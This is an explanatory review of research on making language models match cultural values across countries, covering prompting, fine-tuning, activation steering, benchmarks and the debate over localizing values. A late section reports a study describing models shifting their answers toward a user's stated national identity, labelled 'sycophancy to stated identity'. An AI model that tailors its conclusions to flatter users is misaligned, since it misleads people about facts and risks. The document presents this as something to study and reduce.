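A developer who wants a model to behave differently in Japan and in Denmark can change what the model reads, what it has learned or how it computes its replies. Researchers have tested four methods. They mostly judge success by survey answers, so their results have the same weaknesses as cultural benchmarks.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What changes | Usual test of success |
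|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | The request in the local language | Only the text the model reads | Whether answers match those of people who speak the language |
| Cultural prompting | An instruction to answer as someone from a named country | Only the text the model reads | Distance from the country's survey results |
| Fine-tuning | Survey questions with answers from that country | The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Accuracy on other survey questions or on related tasks |
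| Activation steering | Pairs of texts that express opposite values | The model's internal computations while it runs | Distance from the country's survey results |

Any company that builds on a commercial model can use the first two methods. The other two usually require access to the model's weights.

### Prompt language and cultural prompting

The best-known test of cultural prompting used models that are now outdated. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, revised 2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues asked five GPT models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The models answered first as an average human being, and then as an average human being born and living in each of 107 countries and territories.

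For GPT-4o, the newest of the five models, naming the country cut the average distance from that country's position from 2.42 to 1.57 map units. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But cultural prompting helped for only 71% of countries. The distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, about the same as the average distance without cultural prompting. GPT-4o had little room to get closer to Finland, but that doesn't explain such a large rise. It also doesn't explain why the distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

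*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, from December 2025, separates the effect of naming a country from the effect of using its language. The researchers gave the VSM 2013 to six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in English and in Simplified Chinese. Each model completed the questionnaire 20 times under each instruction, at a high temperature so that its answers would vary. The table shows the gaps between the models' scores and a country's published scores, summed over the six dimensions and averaged over the six models.

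| Prompt | Distance from China | Distance from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 225 | 109 |
| Chinese, no country named | 191 | 145 |
| English, that country named | 158 | 114 |
| Chinese, that country named | 177 | 143 |

Naming China in an English prompt brought the models closer to China's scores than prompting in Chinese did, whether or not the Chinese prompt also named China. They were still about 26 points off on each dimension. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in every condition, although a Chinese company makes them.

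The exact distances are not very reliable. The researchers chose the formula's constants to put the models' own scores roughly between 0 and 100, so the distances depend on which models and prompts they included. They counted a total distance of 90 or less as strong alignment. When prompted in English with no country named, four models were that close to the United States. These distances appear to be based on Hofstede's old individualism score of 91 for the United States. If the researchers had used Minkov's revised score of 60 and changed nothing else, three of those four models would have exceeded 90.

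Developers cannot always specify a user's country, because users rarely say where they are from and their language may be the only clue. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' opinions better. They asked models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. They compared the share of imagined people in favour with the share in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

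Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills matched human opinion more closely in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched it less closely. These trends are uncertain because they rest on only three models per company. The consistency of a model's answers predicted the match better than its language skill did, partly because inconsistent answers cannot correlate strongly with anything. The highest correlations with human opinion were only about 0.4.

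In a larger study, *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages. They also found that naming the country improved the fit more than using its language, and that doing both was no better than naming the country in English. Under every kind of prompt, the models' answers still leaned towards those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Similarly, in the steering experiments by Khan and colleagues, prompted models were still farther from human populations than those populations were from one another.

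The language of a prompt can change a model's advice as well as its survey answers. According to *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models rated a friend's depression as more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when they read about it in English than when they read the same information in Chinese. Earlier research had found a similar difference among people, so the models were well aligned by the usual test of matching local attitudes. But the friend's need for treatment doesn't depend on the language, so a closer match may mean worse advice.

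### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several small models on World Values Survey answers, making a separate version of each model for each of ten cultures. They then tested whether these versions could recognize texts that people had labelled as offensive in each culture's language.

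If the models had learned something about Korea from the survey answers, the Korean version should have judged Korean texts best. But with one Llama model, a culture's own version reached on average only 76% of the score of whichever version did best on that culture's texts, which shows that the training often helped the wrong culture. A high figure would not have proved that the versions had learned different cultures, because ten identical versions would all tie for best and score 100%.

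Some versions got better at recognizing offensive texts, but they also gave fewer unusable replies. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the training mainly taught the models to follow instructions. The training also disturbed unrelated knowledge. On a test of subjects such as mathematics and biology, a Llama model without the cultural training scored 35%, while its ten cultural versions scored from 20% to 49%.

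Training models on survey answers also tends to erase disagreement. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models on 15 World Values Survey questions and tested them on six others in 12 countries. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, including age, religion and general outlook, and the model had to predict that person's answer.

The most accurate model predicted 57.9% of the answers correctly, up from 49.7% before the survey training. But the standard deviation of its answers was only half that of the real answers. It was 70% to 87% as large for WEIRD countries and only 11% as large for Nigeria, where the simulated respondents nearly all agreed with one another.

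A model can gain accuracy this way because the majority answer is the guess most likely to be right. Giving each question's most common answer, regardless of the person, would have been correct 52.6% of the time. Some loss of spread is also unavoidable when a model makes one best guess per person, because 60 words cannot capture everything that affects an answer. But when Ziaei made the model answer more randomly, the spread rose only from 50% to 51% of the human figure. The model had evidently learned to give the majority answer almost all of the probability.

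### Steering internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Dang and colleagues changed these numbers directly. They wrote dilemmas with two opposite choices, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They recorded a model's activations for the same dilemma with each choice attached and averaged the differences over many dilemmas. The result, v, is a direction from one end of a map axis to the other, which they then added while the model worked on new dilemmas:

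new activations = old activations + α × v

The direction v contains no information about any country, so Dang and colleagues tuned the strength α for each one. To match Vietnam, for example, they would adjust α until the model's choices placed the model as close as possible to Vietnam on the map. A negative α pushes the model in the opposite direction. Raising α above about 0.6 had no further effect.

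Combining steering with a prompt that described the country's typical survey answers brought all three models closer, on average, to the four target countries than either method alone. But steering alone also moved the models along the other axis, by 0.72 to 0.81 units for each unit along the intended one. Some of this is realistic, since countries' positions on the two axes correlate at 0.47, but the link appears to be stronger in the models. Adding the prompt reduced this side effect overall, but not in workplace dilemmas, where the unintended movement was still 0.80 to 0.89 units. Steering can also reduce a model's general ability. In the worst case, accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 61% to 53%.

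The test measured which of two options a model favoured, not what it would write to a user. Dang and colleagues do not recommend deployment without human oversight. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) suggests that one fixed direction per country is a poor match for a target with six attributes, and its method instead adjusts the model separately for each scenario.

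### Country and other social traits

These methods usually adjust for country. In August 2026, Wightman and colleagues tested how well a person's country predicts how well a model fits them. They put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They measured fit by how close each model's answers were to those of each of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel.

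Country alone accounted for 7% to 28% of the variation in fit, depending on the model, at least as much as 15 social traits combined, including education, income, occupation and religion. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples so that every country had roughly the same mix of these traits, the differences between countries hardly shrank. Country's shares of the variation are larger here than for single values partly because averaging a person's fit over dozens of questions removes much of the noise.

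But the result depends on the questions. For most of the models, country accounted for much less of the variation than the social traits did on the 21 portraits that measure Schwartz's values. A country setting may therefore be more informative about opinions on public issues than about what people want from their own lives.

The models fitted Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half a step per question on a five-point answer scale. The gap was 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims, and 0.04 between people who live comfortably and those who struggle financially. Adjusting a model for Sweden as a whole would do little to reduce the gaps among Swedes. Even country and social traits together left 57% to 72% of the variation unexplained.

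Fit also has no direction. Two people can be equally far from a model even if one is more traditional than the model and the other is more radical. A developer who knows only that a model fits Bulgarians poorly does not know which way to move it.

### Claude's values in 20 languages

Models already behave differently in different languages, although nobody decided they should. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reported an analysis of 309,815 conversations in which users asked Claude for help with a subjective task, such as giving feedback or personal advice. The sample drew equally on three models and the 20 most common languages on the site.

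A Claude-based tool marked which of 339 values, such as accuracy or encouragement, Claude had expressed in each conversation. Anthropic then reduced these values to four axes, based on which ones tended to appear together. To isolate the effect of language, the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values users had expressed.

| Axis | Languages at one end | Languages at the other |
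|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic (deference) | English (caution) |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi and Arabic (warmth) | English and Russian (rigour) |
| Depth or brevity | English (depth) | Arabic (brevity) |
| Candour or execution | Dutch (candour) | Indonesian (execution) |

Deference here means accommodating what the user wants, which is different from respect for a boss. Execution means giving a polished, confident result instead of dwelling on uncertainty. In Anthropic's example, one user writes in Hindi and another in Russian to ask what Claude thinks of an identical business plan, and its feedback may leave one of them with a better opinion of the plan than the other.

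This analysis uses real conversations, so it avoids the main weakness of questionnaires, but its four axes capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. Claude also did the labelling, and if it labels ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, some of the apparent difference between languages comes from the labelling. The analysis also groups conversations by language rather than country, so Arabic speakers in Morocco and Iraq count as one group.

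Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. One possibility is that training for consistent values works better in languages with more data. It also has not decided how much variation is desirable. Claude's constitution, which describes the values Claude should express, does not say how those values should vary between languages.

### What developers localize and what they hold fixed

OpenAI has published more explicit rules. In 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme of national partnerships, and aimed for ten projects in the first phase. At the time, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) described how far the company would customize ChatGPT as a big question, since this matters to governments choosing between American and Chinese systems.

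The February 2026 statement on localization answers part of that question. OpenAI allows changes of language and tone, but holds several things fixed everywhere:

- The models must not enable persecution, mass surveillance or other severe harms.
- Nobody may use them to manipulate people on a large scale or to erode participation in civic life.
- Users of ChatGPT must have easy access to trustworthy safety information.
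- If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the reply must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

These rules distinguish tone from facts, but much of what people ask a chatbot is a matter of judgement, such as whether to confront a manager or marry against their parents' wishes. OpenAI's aim of reflecting local norms suggests that such advice may vary by country, but the company does not say by how much.

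Some countries have instead supported models of their own. Tao and colleagues mention a Swedish version of GPT from the research centre AI Sweden and a Japanese government project to build a counterpart to ChatGPT. A model developed in a country does not necessarily express that country's values, as the DeepSeek results show. But the results vary between models. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with the Chinese model ErnieBot in *AI models as cultural beings* and concluded that the two have distinct cultural perspectives.

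### A worked case: advice about a manager

Suppose a company sells a workplace assistant in China and the United States. Hofstede's published power distance score is 80 for China and 40 for the United States, so the company instructs the assistant to be more deferential to authority when it advises Chinese users. An engineer in Shanghai asks whether to tell a manager that a project plan contains a serious mistake. The American version recommends speaking up, while the Chinese version recommends trusting the manager's judgement. To justify that difference, the company has to make five inferences about facts:

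1. *The score describes China today.* The evidence is weak. Hofstede's scores are decades old, and answers to the current power distance questions hardly reproduce them.
2. *The score measures a wish to defer.* None of the four questions asks about this. The closest asks how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. Frequent fear raises the score, but a frightened employee may want help with speaking up safely.
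3. *The average applies to this engineer.* Most variation in such values lies within countries. In the data that Taras and colleagues collected, occupation accounted for much more of the variation in power distance than country did.
4. *People who accept hierarchy are better off with deferential advice.* No survey in this literature tested that. The company would need to know what happened to employees who followed the advice, and to the projects they worked on.
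5. *The instruction changes the advice as intended.* The evidence is mixed. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, GPT-5's power distance score rose from 22.5 to 85.5 when an English prompt named China, but in Chinese the same instruction produced only 44.5. These are also questionnaire scores, and in Song and colleagues' role-play tests such shifts did not carry over to the replies the models were likely to give.

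If each inference had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five would be right about a third of the time. Some of them probably have a lower chance than that. Even if all five were right, the company would still need to show that an assistant should encourage deference because deference is common, which is a question of values.

A more modest adaptation needs much less evidence. The assistant could tell the engineer that in some workplaces a public correction embarrasses a manager, and suggest a private conversation. This advice assumes only that workplaces differ, which is uncontroversial. The engineer would still tell the manager about the mistake, but in private.

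### Whether models should adopt local values

People who favour adaptation point out that an unadapted model is not neutral. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets, most of them from Europe and North America. Creators in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2%. A developer who does not adapt a model therefore gives everyone largely Western defaults.

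Those defaults can cause problems. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024) warns of "cultural encapsulation", meaning broad advice that ignores cultural differences and so is based on a misreading of the user's problem. Tao and colleagues worry that someone who drafts emails with a model may express more trust in others, or more support for gender equality, than they intended, and that coworkers may misjudge them as a result. There is also a democratic argument that people in Jordan never gave a company in California the authority to set the moral tone of their schools and offices.

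The main objection is that the average opinion in a country does not determine how anyone should be treated. If 80% of people in a country say that homosexuality is never justifiable, that is no reason to tell a gay teenager who asks for advice that there is something wrong with them. A regional setting would nevertheless give the teenager the majority's answer, and the people who most need a different answer are often in the minority. The Nigerian result shows how completely a model can fail to represent a minority when developers train it to match a country's survey answers.

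Surveys may also understate dissent, because people who fear their government or their neighbours may not answer honestly. A model that repeats the majority view to millions of users could help entrench it. Tao and colleagues cite evidence that writing with a language model can shift people's own opinions, at least in the short term.

Supporters can reply that the default model overrides people too. A devout user in Amman who gets secular advice about marriage is also given someone else's values, and Jordan has many such users. This is a good argument against treating the default as fair, but it doesn't show that the national average is fairer. A model set to the national average would also give some users values they don't share, though they would be local minorities instead of local majorities.

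Another reply is that developers can adapt to local values within limits, as OpenAI does with its fixed rules. Most critics would accept that a chatbot should know local law, holidays and forms of address, and most supporters would accept that it should not help to persecute anyone, even where persecution is popular. The two sides disagree mainly about where to set the limits, especially on advice about family, religion, sex and authority, where local opinion differs most. Survey data can show how large that disagreement is but can't resolve it.

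Pluralistic alignment tries to avoid choosing a single set of values. Wightman and colleagues describe it as considering several perspectives and building systems that meet different needs. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a perspective that someone selects, or give each answer as often as people in the population do.

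A model that matches the population, giving each view as often as people hold it, serves individuals poorly, even though this approach sounds the most representative. Suppose 80% of people hold one view and 20% hold the other. A model that always gives the majority view agrees with 80% of users, but never with the minority. A model that matches the population agrees with a member of the minority 20% of the time, but with users overall only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). It also gives the same person different answers on different days.

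Presenting a range of answers suits the gay teenager and the devout user better, because each can find a view they recognize. But someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and people in different countries would decide differently. A range also doesn't much help someone who wants a recommendation.

If users can select a perspective, there is no need to guess it from their country. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) does this with activation steering. The method has a separate direction for each of Schwartz's values and adds the ones that match a chosen profile. A model that always matches its user's values may seldom challenge them.

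It also matters who does the selecting. The customer for a national version of a chatbot may be a government or a large local company, as with the version eWeek reports for the United Arab Emirates, and the customer's interests may differ from those of users. OpenAI's disclosure rule would help users there notice missing facts, but it is less clear that they would notice if the chatbot recommended obedience slightly more often.

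## Ways to measure and adapt without dimension scores

Developers can study how well a model suits people in different countries without using dimension scores, and so without assuming that four questions about jobs together measure individualism. They can compare answers to single survey questions, test what the model knows about local customs, analyse what it writes, or ask people which of its replies they prefer.

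### Comparing answers to single questions

Much of this work goes back to GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, took from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's global surveys. They compared the probability that a model gave each option with the share of people in a country who chose it. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance:

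distance(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M))

P and Q are the two sets of shares, M is their average, and KL(P, M) is the sum of p × log₂(p / m) over the options. The distance is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the model's similarity is 0.55 to Americans and 0.22 to Russians. The similarity between Americans and Russians is 0.63, so the model is farther from Americans than Russians are. A model's score is lower when it is almost certain where people disagree, even if it favours the majority's answer.

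Overall, the model, an early one from Anthropic, answered most like people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When asked how a Russian would answer, it produced a caricature, giving a 73.9% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians chose.

This method needs no construct, but it still depends on translation, which researchers have to check separately.

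Researchers still use the approach, including Wedgwood and colleagues in 2026. Rystrøm and colleagues preferred it to Hofstede's formulas, which were calibrated on people and may not apply to models. They also measured how much noise to expect by repeatedly resampling the human respondents. The resampled results correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, and the models' repeated answers were less consistent.

Models can also misread the answer scale. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports that a model ranked countries in reverse order on some questions from the European Social Survey. One possible explanation is that the model had accurate information about how the countries differ but applied the answer scale in the wrong direction on reverse-coded items.

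### Testing knowledge of local norms

Researchers can check a model's answers to questions about customs. NormAd, published in 2025, describes everyday situations in 75 countries and tests whether models can adapt to the local norms. According to a summary by Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, even the best models of the time did far worse than people on this test, especially when the norm was abstract or implicit.

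CulturalBench has 1,696 questions written by people about 45 regions. In its 2025 paper, models scored 28.7% to 61.5% and people scored 92.4%, as cited in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026). Those scores are a poor guide to today's models. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions*, which describes a test of eight models on 170 countries, reports that newer models generally do better on such material but larger models do not reliably beat smaller ones.

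The questions in these tests also don't always have one clear answer. Models often made mistakes on CulturalBench questions with several correct answers, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use. For another test, BLEnD, researchers adapted questions from one country to others, which led to a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in China.

Branco and colleagues object that most such questions name the country, which users rarely do. They had nine students aged 19 to 25 write 327 questions in Portuguese that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer, such as what year the republican revolution took place. The models answered each question as written, then again with an instruction to assume a Portuguese cultural context.

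| Model | Question alone | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% | 77.7% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% |
| Gervásio 70B (Llama fine-tuned for Portuguese) | 39.8% | 60.9% |

Gemini could evidently answer most of the questions but did not default to Portugal when no country was named. Fine-tuning had a similar effect to the instruction. Gervásio beat Llama by 14 points when the prompt did not specify the country, but not when it did, so fine-tuning seems to have changed the model's default country more than its knowledge.

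Branco and colleagues treat the low scores on bare questions as poor cultural alignment. But most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil, and the students were told to favour questions whose answers differ in other Portuguese-speaking countries. A model that assumes a question is about Brazil may be making a reasonable guess. The students were also told to favour questions that ChatGPT gets wrong, which lowers scores by design.

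*The Culture Within* (2026) examined this default in three models that judged norms from 75 countries. Naming the United States changed the models' internal state least. Country names that changed this state more also improved the answers more (correlations of 0.49 to 0.65). So telling a model which country a user lives in seems most useful when that country is unlike the United States.

None of these tests measures a model's values. A person can know how a family expects a daughter-in-law to behave and still think the custom is unfair. Likewise, a model with a perfect score could give advice that supports the custom or undermines it.

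### Open-ended tasks

Researchers can learn more about a model's leanings from what it writes when there is no correct answer. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, presented at the language-technology conference EMNLP, Wu and Piper (2026) compared the morals that people and models draw from stories. They machine-translated summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, each into 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people each wrote a moral, for a total of 588, and seven models did the same. Software then scored how similar the morals were in meaning.

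GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote story morals that were closer to individual people's morals than people's were to one another. Readers also preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people. But the morals from most of the models, including these two, varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

Culture made very little difference to the human morals. Morals in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised it by only 0.011 (p = 0.054). Most of the human variation was therefore between individuals, and 42 people naturally write more varied morals for a story than one model does. The models clearly lack that variety, which Wu and Piper interpret as cultural flattening, but a study with one story per country can't show how much of the missing variety is cultural.

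Fernandez de Landa and colleagues studied which countries models choose as examples. They wrote 1,320 questions with the location left open, such as what values shape family life in a "region/place", and translated them into 24 languages. Eight models answered all 31,680 versions. The instructions told the models to choose a place, so they did not mention countries entirely unprompted.

Depending on the model, 43% to 78% of answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. Among the remaining answers, five models chose Japan most often, two chose the United States, and one chose the two equally often. Japan's share depended heavily on the language, at about 27% of answers in English but less than 1% in Hausa. The preference first appeared clearly after supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on example replies, and not in the earlier training on raw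 text.

The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Western leaning in survey benchmarks, because the two measure different things. A travel writer may write about Japan constantly without sharing Japanese views on family or authority. Which cultures models favor also depends on the task. In *DiSCo* (2026), six models chose among 12 cultures without any information about the user. They chose the United Kingdom or the United States about 35% of the time, roughly twice what an even split would give.

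### Asking people about actual replies

With preference data, researchers don't have to infer from survey answers how a chatbot should behave, because people rate its replies directly. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, these participants had 8,011 conversations, many on controversial subjects, with 21 models, and rated up to four replies to each opening message.

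The ranking of models varied by region. One model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven among those from Africa. But random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts may be chance. People in the same country disagreed as well. In the American sample, the most popular model won only 45% of the time against three others, compared with 25% by chance. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards educated Westerners.

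In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with a speech. Most sets of replies had one for each end of an Inglehart–Welzel axis, a balanced reply and a default reply from a Llama model.

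People within each country differed widely in the values they preferred, but the two axes did not explain differences between the countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the requests were not political. The original map depends on questions about God, abortion and homosexuality, which rarely matter to someone planning a holiday. A developer who adjusted everyday replies by a country's map position would therefore be correcting for a difference that this survey did not find.

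That analysis left out cases where someone chose the default reply. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, so the countries did differ. The difference could reflect values, style or the quality of the translations.

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues show how preference data can miss what people want, using the example of a grieving user who would like a reply that affirms their faith. If all the candidate replies are secular, that preference never enters the data. When models generated four replies independently, only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking a model for four replies with "diverse values" raised this to 60%.

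Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared requests, so researchers can study disagreement about the same replies. The dataset covers only five countries, and people may prefer a reply that flatters or misleads them. Kirk and colleagues also warn that satisfying people's preferences may not serve their well-being.

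### Adapting to what a user says

If most disagreement is within countries, a model can learn more from what a user says than from where the user lives. In the earlier example, knowing someone's country reduced the typical error in guessing their position on a value by only 5%. If what a user has said correlates at 0.6 with the value, the error falls by 20%, since √(1 − 0.36) = 0.80. The engineer in Shanghai could tell the assistant how the manager reacts to criticism, so the assistant would not need a power distance score.

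Current models do not always use such information well, as *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports. They may also let a person's country override that person's preferences. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), models gave people the least freedom to follow their own preferences when everyone in the situation came from the same country, so someone who wants to break with a custom among people from their own country may get the least support.

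The opposite risk is flattery. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that three models gave more collectivist answers when users named their country, with effects (d) of 0.55 to 1.21. It describes one model's behaviour as "sycophancy to stated identity". But a user who mentions being from Jordan hasn't given an opinion about family duty. When users do state opinions, a model that adapts its conclusions to them may only tell them what they want to hear. Developers can reduce this risk by letting a model adapt its answers to a user's circumstances and goals, but not its assessment of facts and dangers.

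Adapting to individual users also requires personal information. The most useful details may concern religion, sexuality or family conflict, and a stored record could endanger a gay teenager if a parent or the police saw it. A model that uses only the current conversation stores less, but users have to explain themselves each time.

### Whether survey statistics are the wrong basis

In April 2026, Branco and colleagues argued that researchers go "astray" when they measure cultural alignment with survey statistics. They criticized a study that compared models with World Values Survey respondents by sex, education, class and age, and a benchmark by Sukiennik and colleagues based on Hofstede's dimensions. They argue that what a group regards as its culture usually has little to do with such demographic divisions. For example, Portuguese people of every level of education love fado music. They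 add that the survey approach implies that a model can handle at most one culture.

The fado example is weak because the claim that fado's popularity does not depend on education is statistical, and a survey would be the obvious way to check it. The approach also does not limit a model to one culture, since researchers can compare its answers with those of a different population under each prompt. The argument is stronger when it concerns what surveys leave out, since an average opinion on abortion does not describe the songs, jokes and shared memories that people recognize as their own. But the alternative that Branco and colleagues propose cannot replace surveys of values, because it accepts only factual questions with a single answer and explicitly rules out asking who is right about abortion.

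Zhang and colleagues make a better case against relying on social surveys. These surveys don't include questions about chatbots, so nobody knows how general attitudes translate into preferences for particular replies. Their results support this, since the map's axes did not separate the five countries on everyday requests.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for surveys, although it does not respond directly to Branco and colleagues. Surveys reach people whom paid online studies miss. The survey used in the paper has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries, mostly from nationally representative samples, while the online platform used for the paper's own evaluation had too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Surveys also record each person's answers, so researchers don't have to reduce a country to its average.

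Agarwal and colleagues selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn each person's answers into realistic requests, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. They then fine-tuned a small Llama model separately for five countries. The model's distance from the country's scores in GLOBE, the study of managers, fell by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, the largest drop. Evaluators chose the adapted model's reply as more typical of their country about 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan. In Brazil they chose it 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

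This shows that survey answers can be used to change how a model replies to open questions. But the five adapted models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE scores, so they resembled one another far more than the countries do. Much of the improvement may have come from all five models shifting away from the original model in the same way. Also, the evaluators judged which reply was more typical of their country, but an Indian user may recognize a reply as typically Indian without wanting it from a chatbot.
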